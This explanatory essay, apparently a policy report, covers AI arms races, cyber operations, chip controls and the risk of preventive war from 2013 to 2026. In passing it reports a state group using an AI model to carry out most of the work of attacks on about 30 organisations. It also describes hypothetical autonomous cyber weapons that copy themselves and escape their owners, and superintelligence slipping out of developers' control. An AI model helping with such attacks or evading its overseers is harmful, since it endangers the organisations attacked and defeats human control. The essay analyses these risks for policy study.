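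On 12 August 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that lets private companies take part in offensive cyber operations. The law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) explains that vetted American companies may spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups if the government approves each operation in writing. Each company must post a $1 million bond and report any operation it thinks might kill people or amount to an armed attack. *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the programme excludes hackers who work for a state.

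That exclusion may be hard to apply, because criminals and intelligence services sometimes use the same servers and even the same people. A government that finds an American company in its networks may not believe that the target was a criminal gang. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reported warnings about escalation and mistaken attribution. *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations* (Roussey, 2026) called private counter-hacking unacceptable from France's point of view. Even before the memorandum, the head of France's cyber command had worried about "relatively aggressive" American operations, according to Chatham House.

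Diplomats have meanwhile continued to work on the 2015 UN norms. In July 2025 a working group open to all UN members agreed to create a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, and called for its first organisational meeting by March 2026. Its members are to meet every year, work in two specialised groups and review progress every five years. They decide by consensus, so any country can block a finding that it broke a norm. The working group's most practical achievement may be a directory of officials governments can contact during an incident, which partly addresses Healey's complaint that rivals have few ways to talk.

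### AI agents and limits on access

AI reduces the skilled labour a cyberattack requires. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used familiar methods. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026) reported that the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

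Dubber and Lazar disagree with persistence theorists that AI is a natural extension of the existing contest. They expect rivalry to push states to deploy fully autonomous cyber weapons before testing them properly. They also think smaller powers may want one that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys their leadership. Such a weapon could copy itself across networks and escape its owner's control. It would also undermine the idea that rivals learn limits from each other's behaviour, because an attack might no longer reflect any government's decision.

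Some AI companies have responded by restricting who can use their models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it to a few dozen organisations, mainly so that they could fix flaws in important software. This unilateral restraint applied only to deployment, since Anthropic had already built the model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes making part of this restraint compulsory, through outside testing of the most powerful models for cyber and other serious risks and a government power to block their release.

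Restricted access works only until attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, most likely an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that this takes six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Six months is over three times the 59 days that proved too short for defenders before WannaCry.

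The delay protects more computers when owners install fixes quickly. Suppose attackers catch up after six and a half months, and defenders need the first two to find flaws and write the fixes. If half of the remaining vulnerable computers then receive the fix every two months, about 21% are still exposed when attackers catch up. If each halving takes six months, which is plausible for hospital or factory equipment, about 59% are still exposed. Speeding up repairs could therefore help as much as lengthening the delay.

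Each new model can renew the head start, as long as developers keep restricting the best ones and the gap does not close. Access to restricted models can also leak to attackers. The British agency found that attackers were using illicitly resold access to AI models as well as cheap open ones. Company limits also do not restrain a government that can build its own models or obtain restricted ones. In *AI-Cyber Operations*, for instance, Bearman (2026) wants American companies and officials to agree on safeguards so that the United States can lead in AI cyber operations. The limits hinder criminals and weaker states most. The British agency thought that good ordinary security would have stopped nearly all of the recent attacks it had seen.

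## The first arguments for holding back AI, 2013 to 2024

Researchers developed a theory of AI races years before any AI model could carry out a cyberattack. They worried less that one side would fall behind than that developers on any side, hurrying to get ahead, might neglect safety and build a system nobody could control. Such a system would harm the winner along with everyone else.

### How developers build a frontier model

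A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers train the model by running a program that feeds it huge amounts of data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Using the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both need compute (chips, data centres and electricity), but producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training does.

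By 2023 developers were training the leading models on thousands of specialised chips for weeks at a time, which few companies could afford. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute used in training had doubled about every six months since 2010. But anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them and run the model for far less than it would have cost them to train it. Free equivalents of OpenAI's text model GPT-3 and image generator DALL·E appeared within 14 and 15 months, and the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online. A government that wants to limit frontier AI therefore has its best chance before training is finished.

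### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model of the danger comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI:

1. Each of n teams draws a capability, c, at random between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
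2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins the race.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others do. That choice depends on what the teams know.

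Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth e × s more to the team than a rival's win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the teams choose that level, or full safety if μ/(en) is above 1.

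If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risks than stronger ones.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the result depends on Δ, the gap in capability between the best team and the second best. The leader chooses a safety level s = Δ/e, up to 1. When e = 1, the second team can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's, which is impossible if the leader's safety is Δ or less, because safety can't go below zero. A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

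The formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safer when teams feel less enmity and, in these examples, when fewer teams compete. Surprisingly, knowing more about each other's capabilities can also make it more dangerous. When two teams know only their own capabilities, the winner takes large risks only if both teams are weak. When they also know each other's, two strong teams that are equally matched will both cut their safety. The effect can reverse when skill matters little and enmity is moderate. With two teams, and the importance of skill (μ) and enmity (e) both set at 0.5, knowing the rival's capability lowers the risk from 78% to 67%.

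This need not contradict the case for verification, because verification shows whether a rival is keeping a promise, and the teams in this model have made none. In practice, however, the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate, since an inspector who counts a rival's chips learns something about both.

The formula s = Δ/e is the most useful part of the model for a state considering holding back alone. It implies that a state can be cautious only in proportion to its lead, so one that is level with a hostile rival cannot be cautious at all. This result depends on the strong assumptions that safety and speed trade off one for one, the winner takes everything, and the teams choose only once. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could merge, share technology or agree to be more careful than the race would otherwise allow.

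### Adding luck to the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research is less predictable, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the weaker side a chance. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with this probability:

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the original model.

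When m is low, a state gains little by cutting corners, so both sides stay careful. The risk of disaster generally rises with m. In the paper's main example, knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous only when m is above about 6. Below that, this knowledge makes the race safer on balance, because states that discover a wide gap in their capabilities compete less.

Luck therefore weakens the claim that secrecy is safer. It also makes beliefs about the race important, because leaders who wrongly think a small lead will decide it may give up a lot of safety for a slightly better chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues apply this to the missile gap. Khrushchev encouraged Americans to believe in the gap by boasting in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". If the Soviet Union had credibly revealed how few missiles it had, the race might not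 have happened. The example fits the theory, but nobody has measured m for missiles or for AI.

The paper also covers a race in which the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. Both sides then take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions while its rival gets some of the benefit. This version is probably closer to AI, where every leading developer tests powerful systems during the race.

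### Autonomous weapons

The first large campaign for restraint in AI concerned weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". By January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers had signed it, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban. The signatories expected a global arms race if any major power pressed ahead with developing such weapons. They argued that the weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials, so they would become cheap and eventually reach terrorists and warlords.

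Autonomous weapons can be cheap, which is a good reason to want a ban but also makes one harder to enforce. An autonomous drone can look exactly like one a person controls, and its owner can install forbidden software after inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that countries worried about swarms of small killer drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Inspectors could check compliance with such a ban, but armies would have to give up weapons they find useful.

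Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. An expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on elements of a possible agreement, according to a UN transcript. On 21 November 2026 a review conference failed to authorise treaty negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia thought existing law was enough. The members gave the experts two more years to draft a text and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

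The delay may matter more than the wording. Lamberth and Scharre think a ban can be easier to agree on before armies rely on a weapon, as with lasers designed to blind people. The same was true of the hydrogen bomb and multiple warheads. By August 2026 the chance for an early ban on autonomous weapons had partly gone. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, described them as already in use and spreading fast.

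The willing states could write a treaty without the major military powers, as they did with landmines in 1997. But restraint can be hard to keep up when a dangerous neighbour doesn't share it. ThePrint notes that several European countries have recently left the landmine ban because of Russian threats.

### The 2023 pause letter

The argument moved from weapons to AI in general after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A week later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It proposed that developers use the time to agree on shared safety rules that outside experts would check. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and called on governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed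 the letter, including Elon Musk.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, objected that a pause would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Says Industry Must Develop Guardrails for AI* (2023) reports that he still thought the concerns about AI's dangers legitimate and possibly understated, and that he chaired an organisation devoted to American competitiveness in AI.

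Taken literally, Schmidt's objection overlooked that the letter proposed a reciprocal pause by all key actors, which would have included Chinese developers. It was more reasonable as a prediction, because the letter didn't explain how anyone would persuade them to join or check that they had stopped. The threshold also favoured developers who were behind, since they could have spent the six months catching up with GPT-4 without breaking the rules, much as the SALT I freeze let the Soviet Union finish the missiles it was already building.

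On the other hand, the proposed pause was only six months long. Followers had needed over a year to match GPT-3 and DALL·E, so a rival that ignored the pause would probably have narrowed the American lead without closing it. No leading developer stopped, so this was never tested. Musk announced a new AI company that July.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States and China agreed on one narrow limit in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no definitions and did not provide for inspections.

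The commitment to keep a person in charge of nuclear decisions required little change from the United States, because the Pentagon had already stated the same policy in 2022. It would also be almost impossible to check. Lamberth and Scharre had pointed out a year before the commitment that an adversary probably couldn't observe what part AI plays in another country's nuclear command system. A government could formally keep a person in charge while giving that person two minutes to approve a computer's advice.

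Even so, each leader has reason to keep the promise whether or not the other does, because few rulers want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them. Leaders are tempted to automate mainly because they fear losing their missiles before anyone can order a launch, and the temptation will grow if China moves towards launching on warning. A promise cannot remove that fear, though it may give officials on both sides an argument against automation.

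### Chip controls

The United States had meanwhile begun to limit China's progress in AI instead of its own. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules also covered chips made in other countries, because nearly all advanced chip factories depend on American machines. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies.

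Export controls restrict other states, but they also affect how much the state imposing them can restrain itself. In the Armstrong model, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of a rival, with enmity at 0.5, chooses a safety level of 0.6. If controls double its lead and enmity stays the same, it can choose full safety. But if the rival sees the controls as an attempt to keep it down, and enmity rises to 1 on both sides, the leader's safety level is 0.6, the same as without the controls. A rival that expects to fall further behind may also consider a preventive attack. And a government can use a longer lead to develop AI faster rather than more safely.

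The controls also gave China a reason to build its own chip industry, and foreign suppliers a reason to remove American technology from their machines. In 2023 the rules affected only about 1% of the Chinese chip market, according to Lamberth and Scharre, but that share was likely to grow as the most advanced chips of the time became ordinary. American leverage may therefore be temporary, and using it may make it end sooner.

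### Can AI be counted and capped?

Supporters of AI agreements often point to nuclear arms control. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the comparison. Their paper comes from NIPP, the hawkish think tank that opposed extending New START. They argue that nuclear treaties worked by counting and capping weapons, but AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no difference in the model. They expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools and talent for as long as possible, and estimate that the West could keep control of these for five to ten years.

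Lamberth and Scharre agree that a ban on all military AI is unworkable. They prefer to compare AI with the industrial technologies of around 1900, when governments could not ban chemistry or the engine but did try to limit poison gas and submarines, with mixed results. Governments had banned only projectiles that released gas, so Germany released it from canisters at Ypres in 1915 and stayed within the wording. They think limits work best when the restricted use is clearly defined and has modest military value, when few countries need to join, and when countries can see whether others comply. Rules for how uncrewed ships behave near other navies' vessels would meet most of these conditions. Limits on frontier models would meet fewer, because the models are valuable and their uses are hard to see.

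Training those models is easier to detect. It takes many advanced chips, which only a few factories can make, and a lot of power. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 58,000 American homes. A government could hardly hide many sites of that size from satellites and suppliers.

Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time, weights, talent and electricity cannot be inspected or capped. They are right about weights and talent. But their own policy requires governments to know where the chips go, and they admit that some chips get past current controls. Singapore, for example, charged three men in 2025 over servers with restricted chips. If governments can track chips well enough to deny them to China, they have much of what they would need to cap them. But the United States can deny chips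 without China's consent, whereas a cap requires some way to find the chips already in China, including any that China makes itself.

A cap on chips could survive some smuggling. Suppose training a frontier model takes 100,000 chips three months, and a cheat has hidden 5,000. Those chips would need five years to train the same model, but better methods could shorten that time. In image recognition, the compute needed to reach a given result halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If methods for frontier models improved at that rate, the cheat could wait 20 months, train for 13, and finish in under three years. A fixed cap would therefore delay cheats but gradually stop working unless governments lowered it.

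Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors cannot count what an AI model can do, but the Cold War nuclear treaties didn't count everything that mattered either. SALT I left the United States and the Soviet Union free to add warheads. Under a cap on chips, developers would likewise put their effort into better methods, which nobody can count.

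## Whether a large AI lead would provoke an attack, 2025 to 2026

A state may lose its lead by holding back, but pressing ahead may frighten a rival into attacking before the lead becomes permanent. Jervis thought Cold War arms controllers had neglected this danger of preventive attack. It has become one of the main arguments against racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

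### Why a declining state might attack

The political scientist Robert Powell worked out the standard theory in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, which asks why two states would fight when both know the likely result and fighting destroys part of what they want. They could avoid that loss by agreeing to the terms a war would probably produce, but a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to keep such a bargain. It will be able to demand better terms later, so the declining state may prefer to fight while its chances are good.

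Suppose the two states are dividing something worth 1 in each period. The declining state would win all of it with probability p if it fought now and q if it fought later. War costs c per period, and d is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the state gives the future. As an average per period, fighting now is worth p − c. If the state waits, the most its rival can offer is everything today, which counts for 1 − d, and after that only what the weaker state could get by fighting, q − c. It attacks if

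p − c > (1 − d) + d(q − c)

When p = 0.6, c = 0.1 and d = 0.9, attacking is worth 0.5. If the state's chance of winning will fall to 0.1, waiting is worth 0.1, so the state attacks. If its chance will fall only to 0.55, waiting is worth 0.505, slightly more than attacking, so the state keeps the peace.

The tipping point in this example is about 0.54, so a drop of six percentage points would cause a war. That seems far too sensitive, and it results from assuming that the stronger state will drive the hardest possible bargain later. If that state instead conceded as much as it could without preferring war, the weaker state would get q + c in later periods, and the tipping point would be about 0.34. Powell acknowledges that the theory seems to require a very large shift in power. He also notes that a declining state can often offset part of the shift by spending more on arms. The strongest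 statistical evidence he found came from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power make their policies harder to undo.

### What a decisive advantage would change

A decisive strategic advantage would be the extreme case, because it would reduce the weaker state's later chance of winning to about zero. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how AI might provide one, through new kinds of weapon, devastating cyberattacks or very persuasive influence operations. A small lead could also grow quickly if AI speeds up its own development. Patell and Guest are not certain that any of this is possible, since the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept. But a rival that believed in the advantage might attack even if it was wrong.

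In Powell's model, a state that expects to be helpless later gets only today's share by waiting, which is worth 0.1 in the example. It would attack unless its losses from war would be at least 0.5. If the leader has nuclear weapons, the losses could easily be that large. The value of p also differs here, because the attacker needs only to stop the leader's AI programme and might have a poor chance of doing so. If p is 0.3, losses of 0.2 are enough to deter an attack. Whether a large AI lead would provoke an attack therefore depends on how decisive the rival expects the lead to be, how likely an attack is to stop it, and how much damage the leader could do in retaliation.

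### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some writers think the fear of attack could keep the peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, called this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, had opposed the 2023 pause. They expected a great power to threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that seemed about to give its owner an insurmountable advantage, and each side to avoid starting such a project because it knew this. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to critics that states would be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and that the right measures could turn this temptation into stable deterrence.

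*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to corrupting a model and, in extreme cases, to destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. If the threats worked, fear of attack would make both sides slow down without a treaty.

MAIM would be harder to keep stable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate, as long as enough of its weapons survive. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival finishes, using intelligence about software inside a guarded building. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* accepts that both sides would need to see enough of each other's work and be able to sabotage it. If AI improved very quickly in the last stage, a state might have only weeks to respond, and a mistaken estimate could start a war over a project that was far from success.

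The precedents for sabotage are not encouraging either. The same paper cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyber operations against Iran and North Korea. Germany was already at war with the Allies, so sabotage did not risk starting one. Stuxnet did not stop Iran from enriching uranium, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. China and the United States may have better access to each other's systems. Volt Typhoon's hackers spent years inside American energy networks, and data centres need power. But a power cut would only delay an AI project, and the victim might treat it as an act of war.

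*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies a further weakness in MAIM. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, rivals could only threaten to destroy them with missiles. Developers already have good reasons to improve their security, since they want to keep out thieves as well as saboteurs. These precautions could leave a frightened rival with a choice between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power.

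### Do the reasons for racing count against it?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence and argues that they make the race a mistake. These assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that other states know this and care most about their own survival. If so, those states have a strong motive to attack the leader's project before it succeeds.

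Rivals that are racing to build superintelligence already know what it could do, so the leader can't rely on their ignorance to escape this danger. Keeping the project secret would be very difficult, because it would involve enormous data centres and thousands of staff and suppliers. Rivals might hold off from attacking if they thought they could win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Spying makes the problem worse, because the leader loses its lead if rivals can steal its models, and rivals have more reason to attack if they can't.

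Some advocates of racing have given rivals reason to worry. Katzke and Futerman point to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991". A Chinese or Russian official could reasonably read that as a plan for permanent American dominance.

If a large lead in AI would give a decisive advantage, two other dangers are also greater. Losing control of an AI that could defeat the armed forces of great powers would be a catastrophe. Such an AI would probably have to improve very fast to get so far ahead of all the others, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. If its developers did keep control, they would have the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could destroy American democracy, which it was supposed to protect.

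Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state's payoff is 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same, so they argue that verification that is far from perfect could be good enough.

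That threshold is probably much too low on the paper's own assumptions. If superintelligence is decisive, being the only state without it is among the worst outcomes for a government. Lowering that payoff from 0 to minus 10 raises the required confidence to 58%, and lowering it to minus 100 raises it to 93%. In another of the paper's examples, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider the two outcomes equally disastrous, they will go ahead, and would hold back only if they put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%. The paper makes a strong case that both states would be better off if neither raced, but a much weaker one that either could safely stop alone.

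### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence would be decisive. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that AI would not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or build a perfect defence against its missiles. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect important systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its warheads. The attacker could never test its whole plan under real conditions.

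A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a state has 300 nuclear warheads in separate places, and a first strike has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average three survive, and the chance that none survives is only about 5%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.965% for each warhead. These figures assume that the warheads survive or fail independently, but a cyberattack that disabled the whole command system could make them all unusable at once. Players in the *Hacking Nuclear Stability* war game trusted this kind of weapon, but a real government that relied on it would risk losing several of its cities if it failed.

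Fearon's argument is persuasive for at least the next few years, though it is harder to be confident that it would hold for machines far more intelligent than people. It also prevents war only if leaders accept it. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, points out that a government could attack because it wrongly expected to lose its deterrent. Americans made a similar mistake over the missile gap.

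Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time may be a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to very capable AI, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed leads developers to neglect safety and security. Kreps is probably right that a long period of guessing is dangerous, but her remedy requires openness, and racing gives both sides reasons to hide their work.

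### Would anyone attack?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October, argue that if the United States races, it could lose, it could provoke a war, or its developers could lose control of the AI. They are less sure that a race would provoke a war than that it should be avoided, and they give several reasons to doubt that war would follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not stop a large programme. Bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looked harmless.

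Even so, they think a government might take the risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba. Rivalry over AI could also make existing disputes more dangerous, especially the one over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely a large AI lead is to provoke preventive conflict. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think it most likely, and Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at RAND among those who think it least likely. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which lagging states regularly started fighting, though players in a game don't face the real consequences of a miscalculation.

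Governments have usually been more careful about attacking countries that had nuclear weapons or were about to get them. Neither the United States in 1964 nor the Soviet Union in 1969 attacked China's nuclear sites, although both were far stronger than China. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, when Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. An openly acknowledged Chinese strike on American data centres would be much more dangerous for China than any of these attacks would have been for the attacker, so it seems unlikely unless Beijing became convinced its survival was at stake. Covert sabotage is more plausible, because China and the United States already break into each other's networks without going to war.

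Rendall and colleagues want Washington to avoid giving Beijing that fear. They see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, while a US congressional commission has called for a programme like the Manhattan Project and Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They recommend sharing research on AI safety even if no wider agreement is possible. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since an accidental launch would have harmed both countries.

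### Keeping the lead and promising not to use it

Patell and Guest suggest another approach: the United States would keep its lead but show that it would not use AI to threaten other countries' survival. This would limit how it uses AI but would not require it to develop AI more slowly. The United States sometimes made similar choices during the Cold War by designing its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the greatest ability to win a nuclear war.

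An aggressive leader would make the same promise, because it too would want to avoid an attack before its AI was ready. A promise therefore needs a cost to be believable, and Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Does it reassure a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | Only if the damage outweighs the gains from domination |
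| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI follow rules | No, on its own |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same research | No, on its own |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | AI chips held in another country | Only if the loss outweighs the gains from domination |

Suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 20 in a preventive war. An aggressive leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 120 to avoid the war and go on to dominate, while a restrained leader would accept no more than 20. Any sunk cost too high for the aggressive leader would therefore also be too high for the restrained one. Instalment costs fail to distinguish the two for the same reason.

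A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the penalty is at least 100, the aggressive leader gains nothing by breaking the promise, and the restrained leader never incurs it. This works even though the rival still doesn't know which kind of leader it faces.

The United States could create such a penalty by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The arrangement would have to be very large, and American leaders would have to accept giving another government that much power over them. Patell and Guest consider it far outside normal security policy.

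### Why power and new leaders weaken promises

A penalty that looks huge today may not matter to a state with a decisive advantage. Such a state could ignore foreign criticism, might be able to recover its chips by force, and could accept their loss if AI had made it much richer. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. It is hardest to solve in the case rivals fear most, because a larger advantage requires a larger penalty.

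Intentions can change too, because elections bring in new governments and existing ones may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival refrains from attacking only if the chance that a restrained AI leader turns aggressive is no more than the harm of war divided by the harm of being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the rival attacks when that chance is above 10%. American policy can change quickly, as it did when Trump replaced Obama's limits on cyber operations in 2018. Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders within twenty years.

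Institutions could make sudden changes harder. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike, but the requirement would need careful wording. One 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting, or expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled attack might fall outside that definition because it could be over in hours and involve no troops. The government could also ask developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. Officials could rewrite these later, but a public process for doing so would at least give rivals some warning.

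### Removing the option

The leader could go further and make itself unable to dominate its rivals, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that lacks the most threatening abilities or reliably refuses to help with conquest. It could also build weapons that work only after an enemy attacks, or that switch off when they enter another country's territory. A rival that believed the guarantee would have no reason for a preventive attack.

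Nobody yet knows how to make an AI refuse reliably, and a rival would find it very hard to check that one would. The rival would have to trust every powerful system it knew about and be confident that there were no secret ones. An AI limited to ordinary science might still invent something with military uses, or help build a successor without the same limits. Weapons with built-in restrictions have a similar weakness. A device can fairly easily determine its location, but determining whether its owner has been attacked is much harder, and both sides would have reasons to deceive it.

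Weaker measures could still be useful because rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get that advantage if it is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States would use it to dominate if it did. The combined chance of domination is 15%, above the 10% at which the rival would attack in the earlier example. If American promises reduced the 60% to 30%, the combined chance would fall to 7.5% and the rival would wait. The promises need to hold only until the rival expects to catch up.

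The United States would have to choose its measures carefully, because some could increase the fear they were meant to reduce. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons were close. In the example, a rival that became 80% sure AI could provide a decisive advantage would still put the total at 12% after the promises, and would attack.

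## Slowing AI in one country: the 2026 debate and the size of the lead

Between May and September 2026, Anthropic went from urging democracies to lengthen their AI lead over China to urging them to use part of it for safety. Critics in Washington replied that any slowdown would give China the lead. Both positions depend on how large the lead is and how quickly China could close it.

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

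Anthropic's *2028* (2026) came out on 14 May, while Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating export controls, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* pointed out. The paper describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls on AI chips, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it leaves the loopholes open, Chinese models stay within a few months, and China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces.

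Anthropic thought that Chinese companies had excellent researchers but too few chips, and that they got round the shortage by smuggling restricted chips or renting them abroad. American prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models in South-East Asian data centres. Anthropic said that Chinese companies also used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers so that it acquires similar abilities, and that they opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers.

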